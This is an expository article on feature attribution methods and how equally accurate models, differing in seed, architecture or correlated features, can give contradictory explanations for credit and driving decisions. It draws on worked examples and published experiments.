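# Model uncertainty and the reliability of feature attributions

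## Feature attributions and model uncertainty

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed. Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant because its model rates her risk of default too high and, according to the attribution, her many open credit lines raised that rating. If the bank retrained the model with a trivial change, it might get an equally accurate model that also rates her risk too high, but whose attribution scores the same credit lines as lowering it. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) describes this case and reports such reversals among near-equivalent models trained on real credit records.

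An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let $d$ be the applicant's debt and $c$ her number of credit lines, each in standard deviations from the average applicant. Model A computes risk as $0.6d + 0.2c$, and model B as $0.9d - 0.1c$. In the bank's records $d$ and $c$ are almost always nearly equal, so both models compute a risk near $0.8d$ for almost everyone, and no accuracy test on those records can tell them apart. The applicant has $d = c = 2$, so both models give her a risk of 1.6. Her credit lines raise that risk by 0.4 in model A and lower it by 0.2 in model B.

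Researchers disagree about what the bank should tell her. Some hold that the explanation concerns only the model that made the decision. Others would report the spread of scores over all the good models, or only what those models agree on. Some would withhold the explanation when the models are too uncertain.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it for a classifier with output probability $p$:

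$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

Each score is the slope of the output as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Its sign and size give the direction and strength of the effect. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this idea for images under the name "saliency map". Computing one takes a single backward pass through the network.

A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which to measure the contribution. The method adds up the slopes along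 the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In words, a feature's score is its distance from the baseline times its average slope on the way there. With a baseline of 0, the flat function now yields $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the whole change. This holds in general, and the property has the name completeness:

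$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Blaming something for an outcome means comparing the outcome with what would happen in its absence, which the baseline represents. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. For a loan, the average applicant is a natural choice, but using a different baseline changes what the attribution explains. If we compare our applicant with someone equally in debt who has an average number of credit lines, the attribution assigns the entire difference in risk to the credit lines. A baseline can also be a set of inputs. The scores then add up to the output minus the mean output over the set, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) describes.

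SHAP starts from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. With $N$ the set of all $M$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = E[f(z)\mid z_S]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature's score is the change in that expectation when its value becomes known, averaged over every order of revealing the features. The scores satisfy completeness, with the model's average output as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature scores, only this one satisfies completeness and two further conditions: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls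 when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

Conditional expectations are hard to compute, so implementations commonly treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones with values from other people's records. For a linear model, each score is then the weight times the distance from the average, which gives the 0.4 and the −0.2 above. With the true conditional expectation, both features instead score about 0.8 under both models, because the applicant's credit lines can be inferred from her debt. This removes the disagreement, but it also hides the fact that model B lowers the predicted risk of people with more credit lines.

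LIME approximates the model near one input by a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The procedure switches off random parts of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model $f$ on each altered copy $z$. It then fits a small linear model $g$ to the results. Here $z'$ records which parts were left on, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. They need not satisfy completeness, though Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of weights turns this regression into a way of computing Shapley values.

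These methods can disagree about the same model. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients credit $x_1$ with the whole output, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both answers are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. Studying the effect of the model therefore requires holding the method fixed. It also helps if the method depends only on the function the model computes. Integrated gradients have this property, called implementation invariance, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs on every input receive identical scores. If two models receive different integrated gradients for the same input and baseline, they must compute different functions, even if their outputs match on every test example.

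All four methods concern a single input. Global importance measures how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset, and it can differ from the feature's importance for a particular input. In a toy problem from Baehrens and colleagues, one class fills a triangle. Both features matter equally across the dataset, but for points along two of the triangle's edges, the classification depends almost entirely on one feature.

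### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Two applicants may have identical files, yet one repays and the other does not. This is aleatoric uncertainty, noise in the outcome that remains no matter how many records the bank collects. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is doubt about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. In the example, the bank would need records of people with heavy debts and few credit lines, for whom models A and B make different predictions.

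The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to measure how much the outputs of several models differ. For neural networks, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training about five networks and averaging their predictions. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the full training data in a different random order. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute to train because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so at prediction time while running the same input through the network many times. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets dropout as approximate Bayesian inference.

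One can refit simpler models on bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the original size drawn with replacement from the training data. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this loss of data made their networks perform worse. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, so one can compute the variance across its trees without refitting.

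Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use three of these estimators side by side: 50 dropout passes for a neural network, 20 bootstrap refits for logistic regression and the variance over 100 trees for a forest. In each case the measure is

$$U(x) = \mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(y=k \mid x)\big]$$

the variance, over the models $m$, of the probability for class $k$. On their wine-quality data its average was 0.0004 for logistic regression, 0.023 for the neural network and 0.083 for the forest. The forest was also the most accurate of the three. A gap of some two hundredfold on the same data probably reflects how much randomness each procedure injects (a forest makes its trees differ on purpose), so these figures can rank inputs within one kind of model but can hardly compare one kind with another.

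A second measure comes from information theory. Write $H$ for entropy, $D$ for the training data and $\theta$ for the parameters that specify a model. Then

$$\underbrace{I[Y;\theta \mid x, D]}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H[Y \mid x, D]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{E_{p(\theta\mid D)}\,H[Y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

With an ensemble of $n$ models one estimates this mutual information as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

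$$H\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{i} f(x;\theta_i)\Big] - \tfrac1n\sum_{i} H\big[f(x;\theta_i)\big]$$

Suppose two models both predict a 50% chance of default. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero because their predictions are the same. If one model predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic.

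Both measures use only the models' outputs, so they capture predictive uncertainty. Models A and B give our applicant the same risk, so an ensemble of the two would show no epistemic uncertainty about her, even though the attribution to her credit lines has opposite signs in the two models. To detect this difference, one has to compute the attribution separately for each ensemble member and look at the spread of the scores.

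### Which models remain possible

Any such spread depends on which models one counts. The broadest definition in common use is the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In the notation of *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026),

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{M : \mathcal{L}(M) \le \mathcal{L}(M^*) + \epsilon\}$$

the set holds every model $M$ in a chosen class whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model $M^*$. The loss can be the expected loss over the whole population or, in practice, the average on a validation set; *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives both versions. Nothing in the data fixes $\epsilon$. Brunet and colleagues used a rank instead, training 1,224 models of three types per dataset and keeping the best 3%, or 36 models.

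Models in a larger Rashomon set do not necessarily disagree more. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), shuffling the training data and applying dropout produced the largest Rashomon sets on tabular data, but the models in those sets gave more consistent individual predictions than models from other sources of randomness.

Underspecification is narrower, because the training data, the type of model and all the settings stay fixed and only the random seed changes. The seed controls the starting weights and the order of the data. If the resulting models are equally accurate but different, the training procedure does not determine which one it produces. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises work by D'Amour and colleagues, who showed that such models can match on held-out data and still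 diverge under stress tests. Brunet and colleagues also studied this case, using 100 models per dataset that differed only in the seed. A deep ensemble samples the same kind of variation, so it does not show what a different type of model would have done.

Bayesian statistics replaces the cut-off with weights. Starting from a prior $p(\theta)$, which expresses how plausible each model was before the data, one obtains the posterior

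$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

This avoids the choice of $\epsilon$ but needs a prior, which determines the result where the data do not. The records fit A and B equally well, so their relative weight in the posterior is their relative weight in the prior. A common prior that favours small coefficients gives more weight to A, whose squared coefficients sum to 0.40 against 0.82 for B. It would therefore lean towards counting the credit lines against the applicant, for a reason unrelated to lending. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact posterior for neural networks, so the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on the approximation as well as on the prior.

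### Estimation error, input noise and model uncertainty

Even when the model is fixed, an attribution can be uncertain because of estimation error, the error in computing its scores. LIME draws random variants of the input, so two runs can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty, and Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP express it as intervals around the scores. Integrated gradients approximates an integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the scores add up as completeness requires and to use more steps if they do not. More computation reduces estimation error. When models are compared, this error can be mistaken for a difference between them, so Brunet and colleagues reused the same random samples for every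 model.

Noise in the input is separate from uncertainty about the model. When a feature's measured value may be wrong, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, draw plausible alternative values and recompute the attribution for each. If the applicant's debt is really $2 \pm 0.5$, its score under model A is $1.2 \pm 0.3$. Measuring her debt more accurately would reduce this uncertainty, but retraining the model would not.

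Model uncertainty remains after both remedies. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) divides it into uncertainty from training and uncertainty from the choice of model type, and separates both from estimation error. Even if the attributions are computed exactly and the applicant's data contain no errors, the credit lines still score 0.4 under model A and −0.2 under model B. Each score is faithful to its own model, but, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

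## Why equally accurate models give different attributions

Accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a model can behave a little differently around one applicant's record with little effect on its overall accuracy. Her attribution, however, depends on how steeply the model's output rises or falls with features such as debt and credit lines, either around her record or between her record and the baseline. Training fits the outputs to recorded outcomes and constrains these slopes only indirectly, through other records close enough to show what happens when a feature changes.

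Brunet and colleagues distinguish three properties of a model at a given input: its output, its gradient, and the position of the nearest decision boundary, where the decision flips. Good models can agree on one of these and differ on the others. They trained 200 small neural networks on an artificial dataset with two features, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3%, whose validation accuracy was between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some inputs, these networks gave nearly the same output, but their gradients pointed in very different directions.

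### Identical labels, arbitrary gradients

For classifiers the freedom is almost total if only the labels have to match. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove this as follows. Let $H$ be a classifier that outputs 1 or −1 according to the sign of a score $h(x)$, and let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary. Let $g$ be any continuous, piecewise differentiable function with an upper and a lower bound; it need have nothing to do with the task. Then for any width $w > 0$, however small, there is another classifier $\hat H$, with score $\hat h$, such that

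$$\hat H(x) = H(x)\ \text{ for all } x, \qquad \nabla \hat h(x) = \nabla g(x)\ \text{ whenever } d(x) > w/2$$

The two classifiers assign every input the same label, but outside a thin strip along the decision boundary, the new classifier has whatever gradients we chose.

The proof builds $\hat h$ out of $g$. In every region where $H$ outputs 1, shift $g$ up until it is positive, and in every region where $H$ outputs −1, shift it down until it is negative:

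$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{if } H(x) = 1 \\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{if } H(x) = -1 \end{cases}$$

with $c$ a small positive constant. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so $\tilde g$ has the right sign everywhere and still has the slopes of $g$. It jumps at the boundaries, though. To close the gap, multiply it by $2d(x)/w$ inside the strip. This factor falls from 1 at the strip's edge to 0 on the boundary, so the pieces meet and the result is continuous. Black and colleagues check continuity and piecewise differentiability because they want a function that an ordinary neural network could compute.

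A case with one feature shows the effect. Let $x$ run from −2 to 2 and let the original score be $h(x) = x$, which has slope 1 everywhere. The bank approves everyone with a score above 0. With $g(x) = -x$ and $c = 0.1$, the new score is $2.1 - x$ above 0 and $-2.1 - x$ below it. The bank still approves exactly the same people, but the slope is now −1 everywhere except in the strip around 0, where the score climbs steeply from about −2.1 to about 2.1. According to the gradient, a higher $x$ helps an approved applicant under the first model and hurts her under the second.

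This example also shows a limit of the theorem, which preserves labels but not scores. The original model is most confident at $x = 2$, where the new model's score is only 0.1. Most training procedures minimise a loss on the predicted probabilities, and that loss would usually differ between these two models. If two models had identical scores throughout a neighbourhood, their gradients there would be identical too. The gradients of real models of equal quality can therefore differ less than the theorem allows. They can still differ because small differences in output can accompany large differences in slope, and because the data hardly vary in some directions.

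The theorem also applies only to gradients. Integrated gradients from a baseline of −1 to an input of 1 give $x$ a score of 2 under the original model and 2.2 under the new one, because the path crosses the strip and completeness fixes the total. Completeness therefore determines the sign of the score when there is only one feature, but with several features it fixes only the sum of the scores, which models can still divide differently. The theorem does not establish how often training produces such pairs, though in Black and colleagues' own experiments, networks trained on German credit data shared, on average, fewer than two of their five highest-scoring features.

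### Correlated features

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot bend out of sight between the data points. Its attributions can still reverse. Brunet and colleagues work this out for ridge regression, which predicts $f(x;\theta) = \theta^\top x$ and minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights. Write $\theta^*$ for the best weights and $\Sigma$ for the matrix of average products between features, which for standardised features is their correlation matrix. The loss is quadratic, so for any other weights

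$$L(\theta) = L(\theta^*) + (\theta - \theta^*)^\top(\Sigma + \alpha I)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The Rashomon set with tolerance $\epsilon$ contains every $\theta$ for which the last term is at most $\epsilon$. That is an ellipsoid centred on $\theta^*$, and it allows each weight to move by at most

$$|\theta_k - \theta^*_k| \le \sqrt{\epsilon\,\big[(\Sigma + \alpha I)^{-1}\big]_{kk}}$$

In this setting the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\theta_k x_k$. The applicant's $x_k$ is fixed, so her attribution for that feature changes sign exactly when the weight $\theta_k$ does.

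If the features are independent, the full width of the interval for a weight is $2\sqrt{\epsilon/(\overline{x_k^2} + \alpha)}$, where $\overline{x_k^2}$ is the feature's average square. The interval is wide for a feature that varies little, because the data then provide little information about its weight. With independent features, a weight's sign can reverse only if its best value is near zero. If two features are positively correlated, the ellipsoid tilts, and Brunet and colleagues show that the interval widens as the covariance grows. Raising one weight and lowering the other barely changes the predictions, and therefore the loss.

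For two standardised features with correlation $r$, squared loss, no penalty and a tolerance of 0.01, each weight can move by up to $0.1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ under the formula. If the outcome is also standardised, this tolerance is 1% of its variance. The prediction can move by up to $\sqrt{0.02/(1+r)}$ at an input of $(1, 1)$ and by up to $\sqrt{0.02/(1-r)}$ at $(1, -1)$.

| Correlation $r$ | Each weight | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
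|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 | ±0.14 |
| 0.9 | ±0.23 | ±0.10 | ±0.45 |
| 0.99 | ±0.71 | ±0.10 | ±1.41 |

Suppose both best weights are 0.3 and $r = 0.99$. Changing the weights to −0.4 and 1.0 raises the loss by $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 - 2(0.99)(0.7^2) = 0.0098$, which is within the tolerance. For an applicant at $(1, 1)$, the best model and the changed model both predict 0.6, but the attributions are 0.3 and 0.3 in the best model and −0.4 and 1.0 in the changed one. Weights of 1.0 and −0.4 fit as well as −0.4 and 1.0. When the best weights are 0.3, an attribution can change sign in this way once the correlation exceeds about 0.94.

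The models do make different predictions at $(1, -1)$, but no one in the data has values close to these. At $r = 0.99$, the difference between the two features has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a difference of 2 is about 14 standard deviations from the mean. Debt and credit lines are related in this way in the bank's records.

A penalty on large weights narrows the range of weights in the set. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same data, the best weights shrink to about 0.29 and each can move by only 0.22, so every model in the set gives both features a positive weight. This removes the contradiction, but the model with weights −0.4 and 1.0 fits the records as well as before. The penalty excludes it only because its weights are large, much as a prior that favours small coefficients would.

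### Disagreement among credit and insurance models

Flexible models are much harder to analyse in this way, so Brunet and colleagues measured the disagreement in an experiment published in 2022. They used three public datasets in which the model predicts a bad outcome: a missed payment (UCI Credit Card), a serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) and an insurance claim (Porto Seguro's Safe Driver Prediction). They set aside 30% of each dataset and used the rest to train 408 configurations of logistic regression, a standard neural network and a residual network for tabular data, each with three seeds, giving the 1,224 models per dataset.

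They formed two sets from these. To isolate the effect of the seed, they trained the best configuration 100 times on the full development data, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. To study the wider Rashomon effect, they kept the 36 models with the highest AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random bad case above a random good one. They also checked on the held-out data that no model in either set performed unusually badly.

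Brunet and colleagues then used Shapley values to explain each model's predictions for 1,000 held-out applicants, once with the average applicant as the baseline and once with 100 random training records. For every applicant, they compared the explanations from every pair of models in a set, using only the three or five features with the largest scores, since a bank would probably show only those. Two explanations disagree if their top features, or the signs of those features, differ, regardless of order. They contradict each other if a top feature in either explanation has the opposite sign in the other. The rates below are percentages of model pairs, averaged over the applicants.

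| Dataset | What varies | Baseline | Disagreement, top 3 | Disagreement, top 5 | Contradiction, top 3 | Contradiction, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Seed only | Average applicant | 72.1 | 88.2 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| UCI Credit Card | Seed only | 100 records | 51.1 | 67.2 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| UCI Credit Card | Best 36 models | Average applicant | 83.5 | 92.8 | 46.6 | 62.7 |
| UCI Credit Card | Best 36 models | 100 records | 79.4 | 90.3 | 36.5 | 54.9 |
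| Give Me Some Credit | Seed only | Average applicant | 54.1 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Seed only | 100 records | 35.6 | 47.1 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Best 36 models | Average applicant | 66.9 | 70.1 | 6.6 | 19.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Best 36 models | 100 records | 59.9 | 69.8 | 11.1 | 29.0 |
| Safe Driver | Seed only | Average applicant | 48.1 | 67.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
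| Safe Driver | Seed only | 100 records | 43.4 | 60.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Safe Driver | Best 36 models | Average applicant | 78.4 | 92.1 | 19.2 | 34.2 |
| Safe Driver | Best 36 models | 100 records | 76.6 | 89.2 | 13.0 | 23.6 |

Even when only the seed changed, the top three features differed in at least a third of comparisons. The decisions varied less, with two models in a set disagreeing on between 4.35% and 12.7% of applicants when the cut-off was set to accept half of them. This comparison somewhat overstates how much steadier the decisions were, because two yes-or-no answers agree by chance far more often than two lists of three features. Predictive uncertainty did not reliably identify the applicants whose explanations varied.

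The disagreement rate can exaggerate differences, because two explanations count as fully disagreeing even if the third and fourth features have nearly equal scores and only swap places. Contradictions, where a top-three feature's score changes sign, matter more to an applicant, and their rate depends heavily on what differs between the models. If a bank fixed its training procedure and changed only the seed, 0.2% to 7.9% of comparisons would contain a contradiction. If it might equally have chosen another model from the best 36, the range is 6.6% to 46.6%. This measure can also exaggerate differences, because the feature need only be in the top three of one of the two explanations. A large positive score in one and a tiny negative score in the other therefore count as a contradiction.

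The type of model and its settings don't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of set, because the 36 models differ in their training data too. During the search for the best models, each seed also determined which 70% of the development data a model trained on. Each model was selected using its own validation split, so some may have been selected because their split was easy.

The credit-card data have the highest contradiction rates, and the ridge analysis suggests that correlated features may be the reason. The features include repayment status in successive months, and a person who is behind in one month is often behind in the next. Brunet and colleagues show the explanations for one applicant at the tenth percentile for agreement on signs between models. The repayment status for one month, "pay_2", is among the top five reasons in some models and has the opposite effect in others,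 although all the models make similar predictions. They did not test whether correlation causes the difference between datasets, and leave its causes to future work.

### Separating the model from the computation

Brunet and colleagues reused the same samples for every model, so their figures isolate the effect of the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, instead measured both the effect of retraining and the effect of SHAP's own sampling. They used five kinds of model, from decision trees to a transformer for tabular data, and four datasets: German Credit with 988 records, Diabetes with 392, and ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit with about 45,000 each. In one series, they retrained the model with different seeds and held the explainer fixed. In the other, they kept one trained model and, for each of five runs, drew a new background sample of 100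 records, which SHAP uses to fill in the unknown features.

Retraining usually caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and resampling caused more on the two large ones. On Give Me Some Credit, resampling alone changed the transformer's top feature for the same applicant in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. Hwang and colleagues caution that their seed did not control all of SHAP's internal sampling, so the choice of background records may not account for all of these changes. This is still a reason to discount any report of model disagreement measured without holding the samples fixed, especially on large datasets.

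The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is measured. In Hwang and colleagues' comparisons, the top three features often changed even though the numerical distance between the two sets of scores almost never exceeded what they took as a random reference level. When several features have similar scores, small shifts are enough to reorder them. If a bank tells applicants the three main reasons for a refusal, these shifts can change the reasons it gives.

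### Which part of the seed matters

A random seed determines a network's starting weights, the order of its training data and which units dropout switches off. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates these effects by training pools of 100 networks that differ in only one of the three, or in all of them. It uses networks with two hidden layers for the tabular tasks, which were recognising spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms. For the image tasks, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), it uses 20-layer convolutional networks. It compares two models' attributions for an input only when both predict the same class, so a difference in attribution cannot reflect a different prediction. It then measures what share of the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features the two models have in common.

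On the tabular data, models with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features, and varying everything at once gave similar results. Models that differed only in data order or dropout shared more. This pattern was much the same for gradients, integrated gradients and two other attribution methods. Starting weights probably account for much of the seed effect in Brunet and colleagues' experiment too, although the datasets are different. Someone who estimates model uncertainty by reshuffling the data with the starting weights fixed will therefore tend to underestimate how much attributions can vary.

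The sources of randomness differed less in their effects on the image tasks. One proposed explanation is that chance agreement is more likely for images, because 10% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 values. This seems weak, since two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many values there are. Convolutional networks may instead learn similar low-level features whatever their starting weights, but the experiments cannot test this because every tabular task used one architecture and every image task used the other.

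In the image results, raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy let many more models into the Rashomon set but barely changed the overlap between their attributions. Requiring models to match the best model's accuracy more closely would therefore not have made their attributions agree. This fits the ridge example, where the attributions differ along the direction to which the loss is least sensitive.

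### Driving scenes

*Rashomon in the Streets*, a 2025 study of automated driving, found much larger differences between types of model. Its models predict what a car does next (steer left while driving slowly, for example) from a graph of the spatial relations between the objects around the car. The explanation identifies the object that caused the action, such as a pedestrian on a crossing, and SHAP scores the features that describe that object's position and movement. The study used 2,131 short scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving videos. Human annotators had labelled the relevant objects in these scenes.

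The study trained 100 gradient-boosted tree models, which consider one pair of objects at a time, and 116 graph neural networks, which take in the whole scene. It kept every model with at least 95% of the best one's validation performance, which left all 100 tree models and 32 of the graph networks. It measured how well the models agreed on the ranking of all 42 or 45 features using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

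| Models | Scenes counted | Mean $W$ | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All predictions | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.08–0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Correct object only | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.24–0.61 |
| Graph networks | All predictions | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02–0.24 |
| Graph networks | Correct object only | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.03–1.00 |

The average rank correlation between pairs of the $m$ models is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$. For all predictions, this is 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the graph networks, so one graph network's feature ranking is almost useless for predicting another's.

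The full ranking includes many unimportant features, whose order is bound to be unstable. The trees agreed more closely on which features were among the most influential, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.6 and 0.9, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graph networks matched the trees' kappa only for the single top feature, and their agreement fell as more top features were included.

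Some of the low agreement among the graph networks may have little to do with attributions. The features scored are those of the object each model picked, so when two models pick different objects, their attributions describe different things. The rows for correct predictions avoid this problem, but chance can inflate their $W$. The expected value of $W$ for $m$ unrelated rankings is $1/m$, so it would be high for scenes that only a few networks got right. That may be why $W$ doubles and reaches 1.00 in places. The graph networks actually agreed slightly less on the top features when they were correct. The tolerance was also effectively looser for the graph networks, because the trees were all within 2% of one another.

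*Rashomon in the Streets* proposes two possible causes for the disagreement that remains. A scene may contain several sufficient reasons for the same action, such as a pedestrian on the crossing and a ball rolling into the road, and different models may rely on different ones. The networks may also have more capacity than the task needs, so they can compute the same prediction in many ways, some of which use spurious correlations. The dataset cannot distinguish between these causes because it does not record what the driver would have done without the ball. The study suggests removing an object that a model relied on and checking how the result changes.

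## The view that an attribution should describe only the deployed model

The bank refused the applicant because of a risk estimate from one model. If that was model A, her credit lines raised the estimate. Model B would have counted them as lowering her risk, but the bank never ran model B. On this view, model B is as irrelevant to her refusal as the opinion of a loan officer who never saw her file, and the bank owes her an explanation of how the model it used produced the estimate.

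On this view, disagreement between different models' attributions doesn't need to be fixed. Models A and B compute different functions, so accurate attributions for them should differ. Brunet and colleagues accept that one may see this variety in attributions as a consequence of high fidelity.

### Auditing a model and learning about the world

*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two purposes for explaining a model, which it calls model auditing and scientific inquiry. An auditor wants to check or debug a trained model, and might ask how the surface temperature predicted by a climate model depends on CO2 emissions. A scientist wants to know how CO2 emissions explain the actual surface temperature. One model's attributions can be enough for the auditor but of little use to the scientist, because the model may be imperfect or other models may fit equally well.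 The applicant who asks why the bank turned her down seems to be in the auditor's position.

The same division appears in a long dispute over how to fill in the unknown features when computing Shapley values. The interventional version draws their values from other people's records, while the observational version uses the true conditional expectation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the interventional version is true to the model and the observational version is true to the data, and that the choice depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or the data.

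In their example from a US health survey, they trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input to the model, so interventional values gave it a score of zero, while observational values gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues want attributions for loan refusals to be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the log odds in a logistic regression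 are a weighted sum of the features. Setting a feature to its average therefore removes exactly its interventional score, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to produce the larger drop. The test illustrates what "true to the model" means, but it can't show that such attributions serve applicants better.

Chen and colleagues' other experiment concerns biology, where the deployed model has no special standing because a biologist looking for genes to test doesn't care which of several equally good regressions was fitted. The researchers took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did, because they also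 gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Interventional values did about as well once the researchers fitted an Elastic Net instead, which spreads its weights over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the quantities that the observational values needed took six hours.

The dispute is unsettled even for lending. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes both sides. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, arguing that observational values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer observational values for risk management, because interventional values require running the model on combinations of features that never occur and can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated.

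The second complaint applies to models A and B. To score the applicant's credit lines, the interventional method uses each model's prediction for someone with her debt of 2 and an average number of credit lines. Model A predicts a risk of 1.2 for this person and model B predicts 1.8, but the bank's records contain nobody like that. The two models' scores for her credit lines differ only because their predictions differ for customers unlike any in those records.

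A defender can answer that the weight of 0.2 was in the formula that produced the applicant's score, whether or not such customers exist. This answer seems right for a linear model but is less convincing for a neural network, where the output for the imaginary customer may depend on units that were inactive when the network processed the applicant's record. The interventional score still describes the deployed model, but it partly reflects how the model behaves on records other than the applicant's.

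### Measuring estimation error with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

If only the deployed model matters, the error left to worry about is estimation error. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure it with Bayesian versions of LIME and of KernelSHAP, the sampling method that computes Shapley values by regression. Both start as the originals do, by querying the model on altered copies $z$ of the input and fitting a small linear model to the answers, but they treat the fit as a problem of statistical inference:

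$$f(z) = \phi^\top z' + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

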